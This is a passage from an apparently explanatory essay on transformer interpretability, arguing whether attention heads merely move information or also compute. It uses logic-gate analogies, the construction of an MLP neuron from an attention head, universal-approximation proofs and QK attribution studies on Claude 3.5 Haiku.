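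Two of the answers depend on details. The table describes an ideal previous-token head, in which only position affects the scores. A real one computes its pattern with a softmax, so its formula is strictly nonlinear, even though a fixed rule would work almost as well. Whether an operation is linear also depends on how its inputs are written. The lookup is linear because the equations write a token as a list of 50,000 numbers with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. If a token were instead a single number from 1 to 50,000, no linear map could produce the right vectors.

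NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, fails all four tests because it is linear plus a constant ($1 - x$), uses one source and one variable, and is a fixed rule. A head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" can also fail all four. Yet engineers count NOT as a logic gate, and computers depend on it. An operation can evidently contribute to a computation without meeting any of these criteria on its own.

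### The case for "moving"

A network router is a small computer that reads the destination address on each packet of data, looks the address up in a table and picks the link to send the packet along. We still say that routers move our emails rather than process them, because their function is to deliver the contents unchanged and they calculate for that purpose. Someone who wants to keep the word "moving" for attention can argue in the same way that heads calculate where to read in order to bring information from one position to another.

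On this view, the four criteria are irrelevant because they concern what an operation does mathematically, while "moving" describes its purpose. The description is also useful to researchers. Elhage and colleagues note that once the attention from a position to a source is fixed, the effect on the output depends only on that source. In a one-layer model without MLPs, this lets them describe a head with two tables of token pairs, one for the attention scores and one for the effect on the prediction. Barez and colleagues similarly defend the division between attention and MLPs, saying it allows "more localised analyses" of how a model routes, transforms and stores information.

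Jermyn and colleagues also benefited from dividing the problem. They split the study of attention into six questions and made progress on several, such as whether behaviours spread across heads. How attention patterns form remained an open question. If "where" and "what" had been inseparable, they would have had to answer all six at once. With their first method, they tried to answer most of the questions together, but ran into training difficulties they could not resolve.

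This is a good reason to separate where a head reads from what it writes, but a weaker reason to claim that working out where to read isn't computing, because a researcher can set a calculation aside for later and still consider it a calculation.

The analogy with routers also breaks down in places. A packet carries its address separately from its contents, but a head derives queries, keys and values from the same residual streams. In attention, the reading position helps determine where its information comes from, rather than the sender choosing the destination as it does for a packet. Unlike a router, a head can also blend information from several positions and change it, for example by turning "France" into "Paris".

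The most serious difference between attention and email is that the recipient of an email learns nothing from the route it took, whereas a head's choice of where to attend can itself provide information. In a multiple-choice question, all the answers are already in the text, and the model has to select one. If a head attends to the right answer and copies its letter, the head's contribution is the selection. Describing this head as "moving" information is accurate but leaves out the part that solves the problem. The description fits much better when a head copies information from an adjective to the noun that follows it.

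### Logic by selection alone

The strongest objection to the word "only" comes from digital electronics, where engineers can build any logic circuit from parts that just select or redirect signals.

A multiplexer is a switch with two data inputs and one control input. It passes on the first data input if the control is 0 and the second if the control is 1, and it never alters a signal. If the control is $a$ and the data inputs are a constant 0 and $b$, in that order, the output is $a$ AND $b$. If the data inputs are instead the constants 1 and 0, the output is NOT $a$.

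| a | b | Choice between 0 and b (a AND b) | Choice between 1 and 0 (NOT a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND and NOT are enough to build every function of bits. No single average of the values of two bits $a$ and $b$ can represent their exclusive OR. Computing it takes two multiplexers, one that produces NOT $b$ and another that uses $a$ to choose between $b$ and NOT $b$.

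Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, worked out the theory for relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. One of the equations amounts to a multiplexer. With $+$ for OR, a product for AND and a prime for NOT, it is

$$f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n) = X_1\, f(1, X_2, \dots, X_n) + X_1'\, f(0, X_2, \dots, X_n)$$

The variable $X_1$ selects one of two functions, each with one fewer variable. Expanding those functions in the same way until no variables remain turns any function of bits into a series of choices between constants.

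Shannon also designed a circuit that counts. The current enters on the lowest of several levels and passes one variable after another. Each variable that is 0 switches the current up a level, and each that is 1 leaves it where it is. The level it comes out on gives the number of zeros. The circuit counts only by directing the current along one path or another. Shannon used circuits of this type to design, on paper, an adder for binary numbers "using only relays and switches".

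Fredkin and Toffoli (1982), in *Conservative Logic*, went further and designed a gate that cannot discard a signal. The Fredkin gate, or controlled swap, has a control wire and two data wires. If the control is 1, the data signals go straight through, and if it is 0, they swap places. (Later descriptions, such as Nashiry's, often reverse this convention, which doesn't change what such gates can do.) With $a$ as the control, the first data output is $a$ AND $b$ when the data inputs are $b$ and 0, and NOT $a$ when they are 0 and 1.

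| a | b | Data wires | (b, 0) becomes | (0, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cross | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | cross | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | straight | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | straight | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The gate outputs as many 1s as it receives. Fredkin and Toffoli proved that circuits of these gates can carry out any computation that conventional circuits can, given a supply of constant inputs and somewhere to put the unwanted outputs. They write that all signal processing in their system comes down to "conditional routing of signals".

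A similar example from software is the mov instruction on ordinary PC processors, which is short for "move" and copies a value from one place to another. Dolan's *mov is Turing-complete* shows that mov instructions, with one jump back to the start of the program, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The program does this by using data as addresses. To test whether two addresses are the same, it writes 0 at the first and then 1 at the second, and reads the first. If it finds a 1, the addresses are the same. To choose between two values, it stores them side by side and uses a 0 or 1 as the offset from which to read.

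A Fredkin gate is nonlinear, as Fredkin and Toffoli point out, but with its control fixed it is just two wires, either parallel or crossed, and therefore linear. If one recorded every control signal in a computer built from such gates and held them constant, only wiring would remain, but that wouldn't show that the computer had only been moving signals around. Likewise, an attention head is linear once its pattern is fixed, but that doesn't show that the head only moves information.

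In the AND circuit, the gate does the computing, because neither $a$ nor $b$ contains the answer. The result first exists when one of them determines whether the other gets through. A defender of the slogan might reply that whatever produces the control signal does the computing, but this works only when that signal already contains the answer.

A single attention head can act as the multiplexer for AND. Suppose one earlier position holds a constant 0, another holds $b$, and the current position holds $a$ in a feature that the head's values ignore. If $a$ is 1, the query and keys give the position with $b$ a score of 10 and the constant a score of −10; if $a$ is 0, they swap these scores. The current position scores 0 either way. After the softmax, the highest-scoring position has a weight of about 0.99995, so the head writes about 0.99995 when both bits are 1 and less than a hundred-millionth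 otherwise. This shows that such a head is possible, but many trained heads might be nothing like it, and a computer needs far more than one AND gate.

Fredkin and Toffoli, however, distinguish between moving and computing. Their system has one other component, the unit wire, which carries a bit from one place and moment to another. Neither the wire nor the gate alters the signals it handles, but the wire has one path, while the gate has two and another signal determines which the data take. Applied to attention, this distinction makes a previous-token head a wire and a head that selects by content a gate. I expect most people on either side would accept that, but it distinguishes between kinds of head, so it doesn't support a general statement about attention.

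### Piccinini's account of computing

Philosophers have tried to say which physical systems compute, partly because under loose definitions everything does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock goes through the same states as a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. Many philosophers object that the rock would not have behaved like the gate in other circumstances, such as at another time of day, when it might have cooled instead.

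Similarly, a head that computes its attention pattern and one that replays a recorded pattern produce identical outputs on the recorded text. They would behave differently on other text, so one cannot tell from a single run whether a head is computing its pattern or could have used a fixed one.

*Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) proposes a stricter account. It defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly internal states, by a general rule. The rule must apply to all the strings, and its application must depend on them. The strings consist of digits, which are states of finitely many types, such as a computer's 0s and 1s. A programmable loom follows a program but doesn't compute, because it performs the same operations whatever thread it receives. Piccinini regards lookup tables as borderline cases that we may have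 to settle by stipulation.

A whole transformer fits this account well, at least if it always outputs the highest-scoring token. It takes a string of tokens from a finite vocabulary and extends it by a general rule. A single head fits less well, because it reads and writes continuous numbers. Piccinini counts most neural networks as computing but treats typical ones as "computationally primitive", meaning that their computation doesn't break down into simpler computations by their parts. If that applies to transformers, neither heads nor MLP neurons compute, and the slogan no longer distinguishes between them.

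The later version of the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counts more things as computing. It defines computing in general as the processing of "vehicles", which may be continuous, by rules that are sensitive to differences between parts of those vehicles. This processing must also be the mechanism's function. A head that compares keys and picks the best match seems to be a clear case of computing, provided the comparison is part of what it contributes to the model. A previous-token head that copies is more like the loom, since its choice of source doesn't depend on the text. The averaging head could count as either, because its output reflects the differences between tokens even though its weights ignore them.

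Piccinini's account also allows for the router argument. It distinguishes a computer's processing components from those that "simply transmit digits". A part's classification depends on its function, meaning what it contributes to the capacities of the whole, which Piccinini leaves to the relevant scientists to discover. The answer can depend on what we are trying to explain. Pumping blood is the heart's relevant contribution when we explain circulation, and making rhythmic noises is relevant when we explain how doctors diagnose patients, but once we choose what to explain, there is a fact about what explains it. Similarly, the same head could count as transmitting information when we explain how a model fetches an adjective and as processing it when we explain how the model picks answer C.

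### Which disagreements are about words

Suppose two researchers agree that a head averages its inputs uniformly, that the average is linear, and that it can be used to tell whether the brackets balance. If they still disagree about whether the head "computes", they disagree about what the word means. The same is true of the embedding lookup and of a head that writes "Tuesday" for "Monday". The third step of the argument is true if "computing" means applying a nonlinear function and false if it means combining variables, and nothing about transformers favours either meaning. It would be clearer to say that a head with a fixed attention pattern is linear.

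The disagreement over the fourth step is only partly about wording. We can call the choice of a source "selection", but that doesn't show it isn't computation, because a computer can be built from selection alone. Anyone who accepts that a machine made of Fredkin gates computes has to accept this, whichever definition they prefer. The slogan could still be defended as the weaker claim that selection in trained models is too simple to matter much, or that it mainly helps deliver information.

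That claim could be true or false of a given model. Under the fixed-rule criterion, the test is to replace the computed pattern with a constant one and measure how much worse the predictions get, which may differ between heads and between kinds of text. Under the single-source criterion, the test is to measure how often heads blend several positions instead of reading one. If "moving" refers to function, the test must show whether later layers use the content that a head delivers or the fact that it came from one source and not another. In the multiple-choice case, an experimenter could swap the contents of two answers and see whether the head's choice follows the content or stays with the position.

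## What the softmax adds, and how attention can reproduce an MLP

The argument that attention only moves information relies on the fact that a head is linear when its attention pattern is fixed. MLPs have a similar property, so this fact doesn't set attention apart from them.

### Freezing a ReLU layer

A ReLU neuron in effect multiplies its input by a switch, which is 1 if the input is positive and 0 if not. If the diagonal matrix $D(x)$ holds the switches of all the neurons in a layer, the layer is

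$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Suppose we run the model once, record which neurons are on, and hold those on/off states fixed. The MLP layer is then linear plus a constant, for the same reason that a head with a frozen attention pattern is linear. In both the MLP layer and the head, $h(x) = (A(x) \otimes W_{OV})\,x$, a gate that depends on the input multiplies a linear function of the input, and the nonlinearity comes from that dependence.

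For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When $x$ is 3, the neuron that reads $x$ is on and the one that reads $-x$ is off. If we freeze those on/off states, the layer returns $x$ for every input, so it gives −2 for an input of −2 when the right answer is 2.

One can also reverse the thought experiment in which Elhage and colleagues replay recorded attention patterns, by recording and replaying whether each ReLU neuron is on or off while the heads compute their patterns as usual. Attention is then the model's only source of nonlinearity apart from normalisation. If the original experiment showed that attention only moves information, this one would show the same about MLPs.

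The two kinds of layer differ in how far the input can change before a frozen gate becomes inaccurate. A ReLU switch flips only when the neuron's input crosses zero, so a frozen ReLU layer usually remains exactly right for every input close enough to the recorded one. Attention weights shift with almost any change in the scores. Doubling the input to a ReLU layer without biases also flips no switches and exactly doubles the output, whereas the output of a head that recomputes its pattern can change very differently. By these measures, the ReLU layer is closer to linear.

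Like MLPs, attention layers that compute their own patterns are nonlinear, so a transformer without MLPs doesn't collapse into a single linear map. Textbooks usually attribute the transformer's nonlinearity to the MLP. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, for example, credits the ReLU with introducing it.

### Where a head's nonlinearity comes from

A head would be nonlinear even without the softmax. If it used the raw scores as weights, its output before the output matrix would be $\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$. Queries, keys and values are each linear in the residual streams, so doubling the residual streams would multiply this output by eight instead of two. Researchers call such designs "linear attention" because the compute they need grows linearly with the length of the text, even though the function is not linear.

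The softmax adds an exponential and a normalisation. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) relates softmax attention to linear attention through the series $\exp(s) = 1 + s + s^2/2 + \dots$, where linear attention corresponds to stopping at the first power of the score $s$. In the paper's experiments, attention that included terms up to the tenth power behaved much like softmax attention, and dividing by any of several measures of a vector's length worked about as well as dividing by the softmax's total.

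The exponential makes it easier for a head to concentrate its weight on one position. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 9. Weights proportional to the scores would be 0.53 and 0.47, and multiplying both scores by ten would not change those weights. The softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and multiplying both scores by ten raises the larger weight to 0.99995. A head whose query and key matrices have large enough entries can therefore turn a small difference in scores into nearly all the weight on one position.

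With only two positions to choose from, the softmax reduces to a simpler function. The weight on a position depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's, and for a difference $z$ it is

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}$$

The sigmoid also appears inside MLPs that use SiLU, a common activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. SiLU resembles ReLU, but its gate varies smoothly between 0 and 1 instead of jumping from one to the other.

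### An MLP neuron built from a head

Huben and Morris use this coincidence to prove that an attention head can implement an MLP neuron. A neuron with input weights $w$ and output weights $u$ computes $z = w \cdot x$ from the residual stream $x$ at its position and adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u$ to that stream.

To build the same thing from attention, add one extra position to the text, called the bias token, and one extra coordinate to the residual stream. The extra coordinate is 1 at the bias token and 0 everywhere else, and all the other coordinates of the bias token are 0. Then change the mask so that each ordinary token can attend only to itself and to the bias token. The head has an internal dimension of 1, so its queries, keys and values are single numbers:

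- The query at an ordinary token is $z$.
- The key is 0 at an ordinary token and −1 at the bias token.
- The value is $z$ at an ordinary token and 0 at the bias token.

The token's score for itself is $z \times 0 = 0$, and its score for the bias token is $z \times (-1) = -z$. The first exceeds the second by $z$, so the token attends to itself with weight $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. The rest of the weight goes to the bias token, whose value is 0. The weighted sum is therefore

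$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) \cdot z + \mathrm{sigmoid}(-z) \cdot 0 = \mathrm{SiLU}(z)$$

The output matrix multiplies this by $u$, which completes the neuron.

| Neuron's input $z$ | Score for itself | Score for bias token | Weight on itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.881 | 1.762 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.119 | −0.238 |

The match is exact for SiLU and approximate for other activation functions. Huben and Morris note that $\mathrm{SiLU}(kz)/k$ is never more than $0.2785/k$ away from ReLU, so with $k = 100$ the error stays below 0.003. For GELU, which the GPT models use, a similar rescaling stays within about 0.02. Because the outputs of heads add up, one head per neuron is enough to reproduce a whole MLP layer.

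This head moves nothing between positions, since the only other position it can read from contributes zero. Its attention pattern determines how much of the token's own value it outputs. Freezing the pattern makes the head linear, just as freezing the gate makes the neuron linear. The head and the neuron are the same function, so under any of the four criteria for computing, either both compute or neither does.

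Huben and Morris then convert entire transformers by replacing every MLP layer and adjusting the original heads to ignore the bias token. The conversion relies on layers adding to the residual stream. The new heads write nothing at the bias token, so if each layer replaced the residual stream, the 1 stored there would disappear after one layer. They use this to reconcile their result with the 2021 finding by Dong and colleagues that attention without MLPs or residual connections rapidly makes all positions alike. The proof also assumes that normalisation leaves the added coordinate and token unchanged, which holds only if the model normalises the original coordinates separately.

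### What the conversion costs

Huben and Morris calculate that using one head per neuron would add 49,152 heads to each layer of GPT-3, which already has 96. That is about 500 times as many heads, but each new one is tiny, and the MLP layers of such a model have only about twice as many parameters as its attention layers. The converted model would probably also run more slowly, because it replaces large matrix multiplications with many small ones and calculates scores that the mask then discards.

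Another problem is that the proof needs an unusual mask, and the mask is part of the architecture. The proof therefore does not yet show that some setting of the weights makes an ordinary transformer do the same. Huben and Morris address this by moving the mask into the QK circuit. They append a position label to each residual stream and add a very large number to the score of every pair that the special mask would allow, so the softmax gives all other pairs almost no weight. The result is an approximation, but the error can be made as small as one likes. With the usual mask, which hides later positions, the bias token has to come at the start of the text.

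The large numbers would make such a model hard to train. For GPT-2, the paper's formula gives a number above a billion to make the error too small for a standard 32-bit number to represent. That is a safe upper limit, and much smaller numbers may work in practice.

A related construction from an online forum uses three attention layers for each MLP layer: one to multiply by $W_1$, one to apply the activation function, and one to multiply by $W_2$. It also relies on large scores in place of a special mask, and code for it reproduced each step almost perfectly on small random matrices. But the activation step again needs one head per neuron, which in the smallest GPT-2 means about 3,000 heads per layer instead of 12. The author agreed that this was too inefficient to be practical.

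Huben and Morris converted MLPs into attention heads to make them easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had found attention easier to analyse than MLPs, so Huben and Morris hoped that researchers could apply the methods used on attention to the converted MLPs. The main obstacle is the number of heads the conversion requires.

### Networks trained without MLP layers

Four years before this proof, researchers at Facebook had trained language models that consisted only of attention layers. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, began by replacing the ReLU in an MLP layer with a softmax and dropping the biases:

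$$y = U\,\mathrm{softmax}(Vx) = \sum_i a_i\, U_i$$

This is the formula for attention, with the vector $x$ as the query, the rows of $V$ as keys, and the columns $U_i$ of the other matrix as values. The only difference from ordinary attention is that the keys and values are fixed weights instead of being computed from the text.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues then merged the attention and MLP layers. They gave each head persistent vectors, which are key-value pairs that the model learns in training and reuses unchanged for every text. A single softmax divides the head's attention between these vectors and the tokens. Huben and Morris's construction would need only one persistent vector per head, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave each layer 1,024 or 2,048.

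The models performed well for their size on two tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better. On enwik8, which tests predicting Wikipedia text character by character, the larger one scored 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters. An otherwise similar transformer with MLPs had needed 209 million for the same score. On WikiText-103, which tests predicting words, an all-attention model reached a perplexity of 20.6, compared with 24.0 for the best earlier model of similar size. A much larger transformer reached 18.3.

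Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained a version without persistent vectors, which is a transformer with its MLPs removed and not replaced. It performed poorly, but it also had only 38 million parameters, about a third as many as the version with persistent vectors. The comparison therefore cannot show whether it did worse because attention to the text alone cannot replace what the MLPs compute, as the usual division of labour implies, or because it had less capacity.

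How the two layers were merged also mattered. The model did badly when half the heads attended only to tokens and the other half only to persistent vectors. Keeping a separate layer with softmax in place of ReLU was also worse than the merged design. The models apparently benefited from dividing the same attention weight between tokens and persistent vectors.

Mainstream language models, including GPT-3 the following year, kept their MLPs, and in 2023 Huben and Morris still described it as unknown whether attention-only transformers could compete in practice. The experiment nevertheless shows more than that suitable weights exist, because training found them. The persistent vectors can fairly be called a form of MLP, but this means the same mechanism can do the job of attention or of an MLP, depending on whether its keys and values come from the text or from stored parameters.

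### Computing by choosing among constants

Researchers have long known that an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, given enough neurons. This property is called universal approximation. Earlier proofs that transformers have it generally relied on their MLPs. In 2025, two papers by largely the same researchers showed that softmax attention combined with linear maps has this property without MLPs.

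The basic step of the proof in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is to make attention imitate a clipped linear function. Let $y = w \cdot x + t$, where $x$ is a token's vector and $t$ is a constant. The clipped function outputs $y$ when it lies between two limits $a$ and $b$, and the nearer limit otherwise. With a lower limit of 0 and a very high upper limit, it acts as a ReLU neuron.

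They place a series of evenly spaced values $L_0, L_1, L_2, \dots$ between the limits, called anchors, and store one at each position of the sequence. The head has to attend to the anchor nearest to $y$, so its scores should fall as the squared distance grows:

$$-(y - L_k)^2 = 2yL_k - L_k^2 - y^2$$

The last term adds the same amount to every anchor's score, so it doesn't change the softmax's output. The remaining terms are the dot product of a query $(y, 1)$ with a key $(2L_k, -L_k^2)$, which a head can compute as a score.

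For example, suppose the limits are 0 and 1, the anchors are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the scores are multiplied by 1,000 to make the choice sharp. If $y$ is 0.62, the anchor at 0.6 gets a weight of about 0.998 and the head outputs almost exactly 0.6. If $y$ is 3, the nearest anchor is 1, so the head clips $y$ to 1 without any further mechanism. Closer anchors reduce the rounding error, and larger scores reduce the error from blending neighbouring anchors. In the theorem, the rounding error is at most $(b - a)/p$ for $p$ anchors. Several heads can also divide the anchors between them.

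The values in this head are all constants, so its output depends on $x$ only through the attention pattern. If we froze the pattern, the head would still be linear plus a constant, as the equations require, but it would output 0.6 for every input and lose the function it computed.

Hu and colleagues extend the construction from clipped linear functions to arbitrary ones by dividing the space of possible inputs into a grid. A layer of many heads computes a number for each grid point, which is highest for the point whose cell contains the input. A linear map then adds a table with the desired output at every grid point, and a second attention layer picks the entry for the point with the highest number. Together, the two layers work as a lookup table. If the input has four positions with five numbers each, and the range of each number is divided into ten intervals, the grid would have $10^{20}$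 points.

*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one head is enough. The head's scores also favour the nearest grid point, but the detailed proof stores the answers in the keys, as logarithms that the softmax turns back into weights. Each grid point appears with both a positive and a negative fixed value. In the simplest case, with a single output number that should be 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the head gives a weight of 0.75 to a value of +1 and 0.25 to a value of −1, so the weighted sum is 0.5. Here the attention weights contain the answer, so it would be misleading to say that they only select where to read.

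### The linear maps that these theorems allow

Neither theorem is about an ordinary transformer with its MLPs deleted. Liu and colleagues put a linear layer in front of the head. If $Z$ is the input with one column per position, this layer computes

$$\mathrm{Linear}(Z) = \sum_i P_i\, Z\, Q_i + R$$

The matrices $P_i$ combine numbers within a position, the matrices $Q_i$ combine positions and can change the number of positions, and $R$ adds constants. In the proof, this layer takes the dot product of every grid point with the entire input, so each score depends on the whole text before attention begins. The linear layer thus gathers information from all positions, and the head then performs the nonlinear computation.

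Hu and colleagues use simpler maps before their first layer. For a single head, the map leaves the tokens where they are, lengthens the sequence, and adds rows of constants that include the anchors. With several heads, it only has to append a label for each position, like a standard position signal. But their attention layer also has an output matrix that acts on positions, and in the proof for arbitrary functions this matrix adds up results from different positions. The map between the two layers supplies the table of answers.

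An ordinary transformer has no linear layer that mixes positions. Heads that attend by position could probably do the mixing instead, using more layers, but the theorems do not cover that case or the mask that hides later tokens. Still, the added maps are all linear, and linear maps alone cannot approximate an arbitrary function, so the softmax attention must supply the nonlinearity.

### What the proofs can and cannot refute

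A defender of the slogan can reply that these are only existence results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that standard training may not find the weights in their proof. A lookup table with $10^{20}$ entries is also not a plausible description of any real model.

Hu and colleagues' experiments narrow the gap only a little. They trained small two-layer attention models from random weights to imitate a ReLU network, and the error fell as they added heads or positions. This shows that training can make attention and linear maps fit a nonlinear function, but not that the models do it by selecting among anchors. Their figures of attention settling on particular anchors come from one-layer models in which they had written the anchors into the keys by hand.

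Existence proofs can also divide the work the opposite way. In one proof in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025), attention only averages. The vectors are large enough to give each token its own block of coordinates, so the average preserves the entire sequence, and the MLP then computes the function. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) uses attention to choose a template output for each region of the input space and the MLP to refine it. Transformers can approximate functions with the work divided in any of these ways, so the ability to approximate a function is not evidence of how a trained model divides it.

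The proofs refute the claim that attention's equations limit it to moving information. A single head that equals an MLP neuron is a sufficient counterexample, even if it would be impractical to build a model from such heads. Huben and Morris's result matters more here than the universal approximation theorems because it is exact, concerns one head and one neuron, and doesn't need a linear map that mixes positions.

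The trained heads that attend by default to tokens with small value vectors can gate information much as the constructed head does. When such a head divides its weight between a default token and an informative one, it multiplies the informative value by a gate between 0 and 1. The constructed head attends only to its own token and a bias token, which is arguably not attention in the usual sense. A trained head can also apply the gate to information from another position, so it may move and process that information in the same step.

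## Matching queries with keys as a comparison

In Huben and Morris's construction, the attention weight is a gate that depends only on the token's own residual stream. But an attention score can depend on both the residual stream at the position that reads and the one at the position it might read from, so the weight can reflect how the two are related, for instance whether a word fits an earlier one.

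### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Suppose the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, where feature $m$ has direction $f_m$ and strength $a_m$. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{m,n} a_m(x_i)\, a_n(x_j)\; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n$$

Each term multiplies the strength of one feature at the reading position, the strength of one feature at the source, and a fixed number from the weights. That number determines whether the pair raises or lowers the attention score. If either feature is absent, the term is zero, so for features that are either on or off, each term is a weighted AND. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either residual stream when the other is held constant, but not in both together.

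Kamath and colleagues use this sum, in a method they call QK attribution, to explain why a head attends where it does. They decompose the residual streams with sparse autoencoders, compute the terms for a pair of positions and list them by size. The full sum also has terms for the autoencoder's bias and for whatever it fails to reconstruct. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the fixed numbers from the strengths, so one can see from the weights alone which pairs of features raise the score. Bushnaq and colleagues expand the score in the same way, using parts of the weight matrices instead of features.

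A head's weights cannot set all these numbers freely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of $W_Q^\top W_K$ is at most the length of the head's queries, which are much shorter than the residual stream. If every feature had its own independent direction, a head with queries of length 64 could typically check for only about 64 unrelated pairs. But *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a set of research notes, describes a construction that checks for roughly one pair per parameter if few features are active at once and small errors are acceptable. That would be tens of thousands of pairs or more. The notes present this as a "natural modification" of the story that attention heads move information.

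In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks the same question about a whole layer. To recover a given set of relations between tokens, the combined length of the heads' keys must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relations divided by the length of the residual stream vector. For a fixed combined length, several small heads can store more relations than one large head, even if each token has only one target, because the relations interfere less. In small trained models, performance jumped sharply near the predicted capacity.

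A position's attention weight depends on the scores at other positions as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across all of them. QK attribution explains the scores, but not how the score at one position affects the weight at another. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at the other positions, including the negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

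### A comparison that neither position contains

A very small head shows what this competition can do. Let the reading position hold a number $a$ and an earlier position hold a number $b$, each either 1 or −1. The query is $2a$ and the key is $2b$, so the score is $4ab$. The value at the earlier position is 1 whatever $b$ is. The only other position is a null position, with a score of 0 and a value of 0. (The reading position can serve as the null position if its key and value are 0 whatever $a$ is.) The output is then the weight on the earlier position, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4ab)$.

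| $a$ | $b$ | Score | Value read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.982 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 0.018 |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 0.982 |

The output shows whether $a$ equals $b$, which neither position held on its own. If $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips, the chance that they are equal is still one half after we learn one of them. The value doesn't contain the answer either, because it never changes. If we freeze the attention pattern from a text where $a$ and $b$ are equal, the output is 0.982 for every text, so it no longer shows whether they are equal.

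Reversing the sign of the key makes the head detect whether the two bits differ, which is exclusive OR. A plain average of the two bits' values cannot represent exclusive OR, but the null position supplies a value that depends on neither bit. The head counts as computing under all four criteria discussed earlier except the single-source criterion, which also excludes AND.

An MLP could make the same comparison, for example by taking the absolute value of $a + b$, but only after a head had moved $b$ to the position of $a$. The head above does not move $b$. Its output is the same whether both numbers are 1 or both are −1, so a later layer that receives only this output cannot recover $b$.

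The same head also detects whether any of many earlier positions matches, but it needs larger scores. Fifty mismatches at a score of −4 together get almost as much weight as the null position, so the output rises to 0.48 even though nothing matches. With scores of 10 for a match and −10 for a mismatch, the output in this case stays near 0.002.

### Finding a name, an opposite and an answer

Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To find the relevant heads, they calculated how much each one contributes to the influence of a feature $s$ at position $j$ on a feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. In the notation used here, this contribution, the head loading, is

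$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(f_t^\top\, W_{OV}^h\, f_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

The bracketed term measures how well the OV circuit turns one feature into the other, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, which QK attribution then explains.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which a model completes a repeated phrase the way it appeared earlier. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns had already shown that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. The new method found two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

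To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the feature for "name of aunt or uncle" at the "Sally" token, but only where it entered the QK circuits of the important heads. When they removed it there, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so later heads had probably been compensating.

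A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one score can combine several matches. At the second "Mary", features for "Mary" interacted with a feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue", and features for an aunt's or uncle's name interacted with each other. Features from one pair interacted only weakly with features from the other. Kamath and colleagues found other contributions to the score, including a general bias towards names. They did not study how position affects these scores, although it should matter when a text contains several titled names.

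Another prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and Haiku answers "grand" (big). A limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". These heads' attention scores depend partly on "opposite" features at the reading position and on "adjective" features at the source. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, Haiku began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The QK circuit thus helps determine whether the heads apply the OV circuit's change from "small" to "large" in this text.

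Haiku also answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carried the letter B to the end of the prompt attended to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of that option. They tended to do this somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers could change Haiku's answer by weakening this feature on B and adding it to A or C, so the choice depends on the feature rather than the option's place in the list.

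Jermyn and colleagues had suggested that all the interesting logic in such a question is in choosing which answer to attend to. In this example, some of the logic comes earlier, because the heads at the end attend to an option the model has already marked as correct. The mark seems to come from combining features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but Kamath and colleagues could not trace how, because the autoencoders' errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

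### Heads that check a statement

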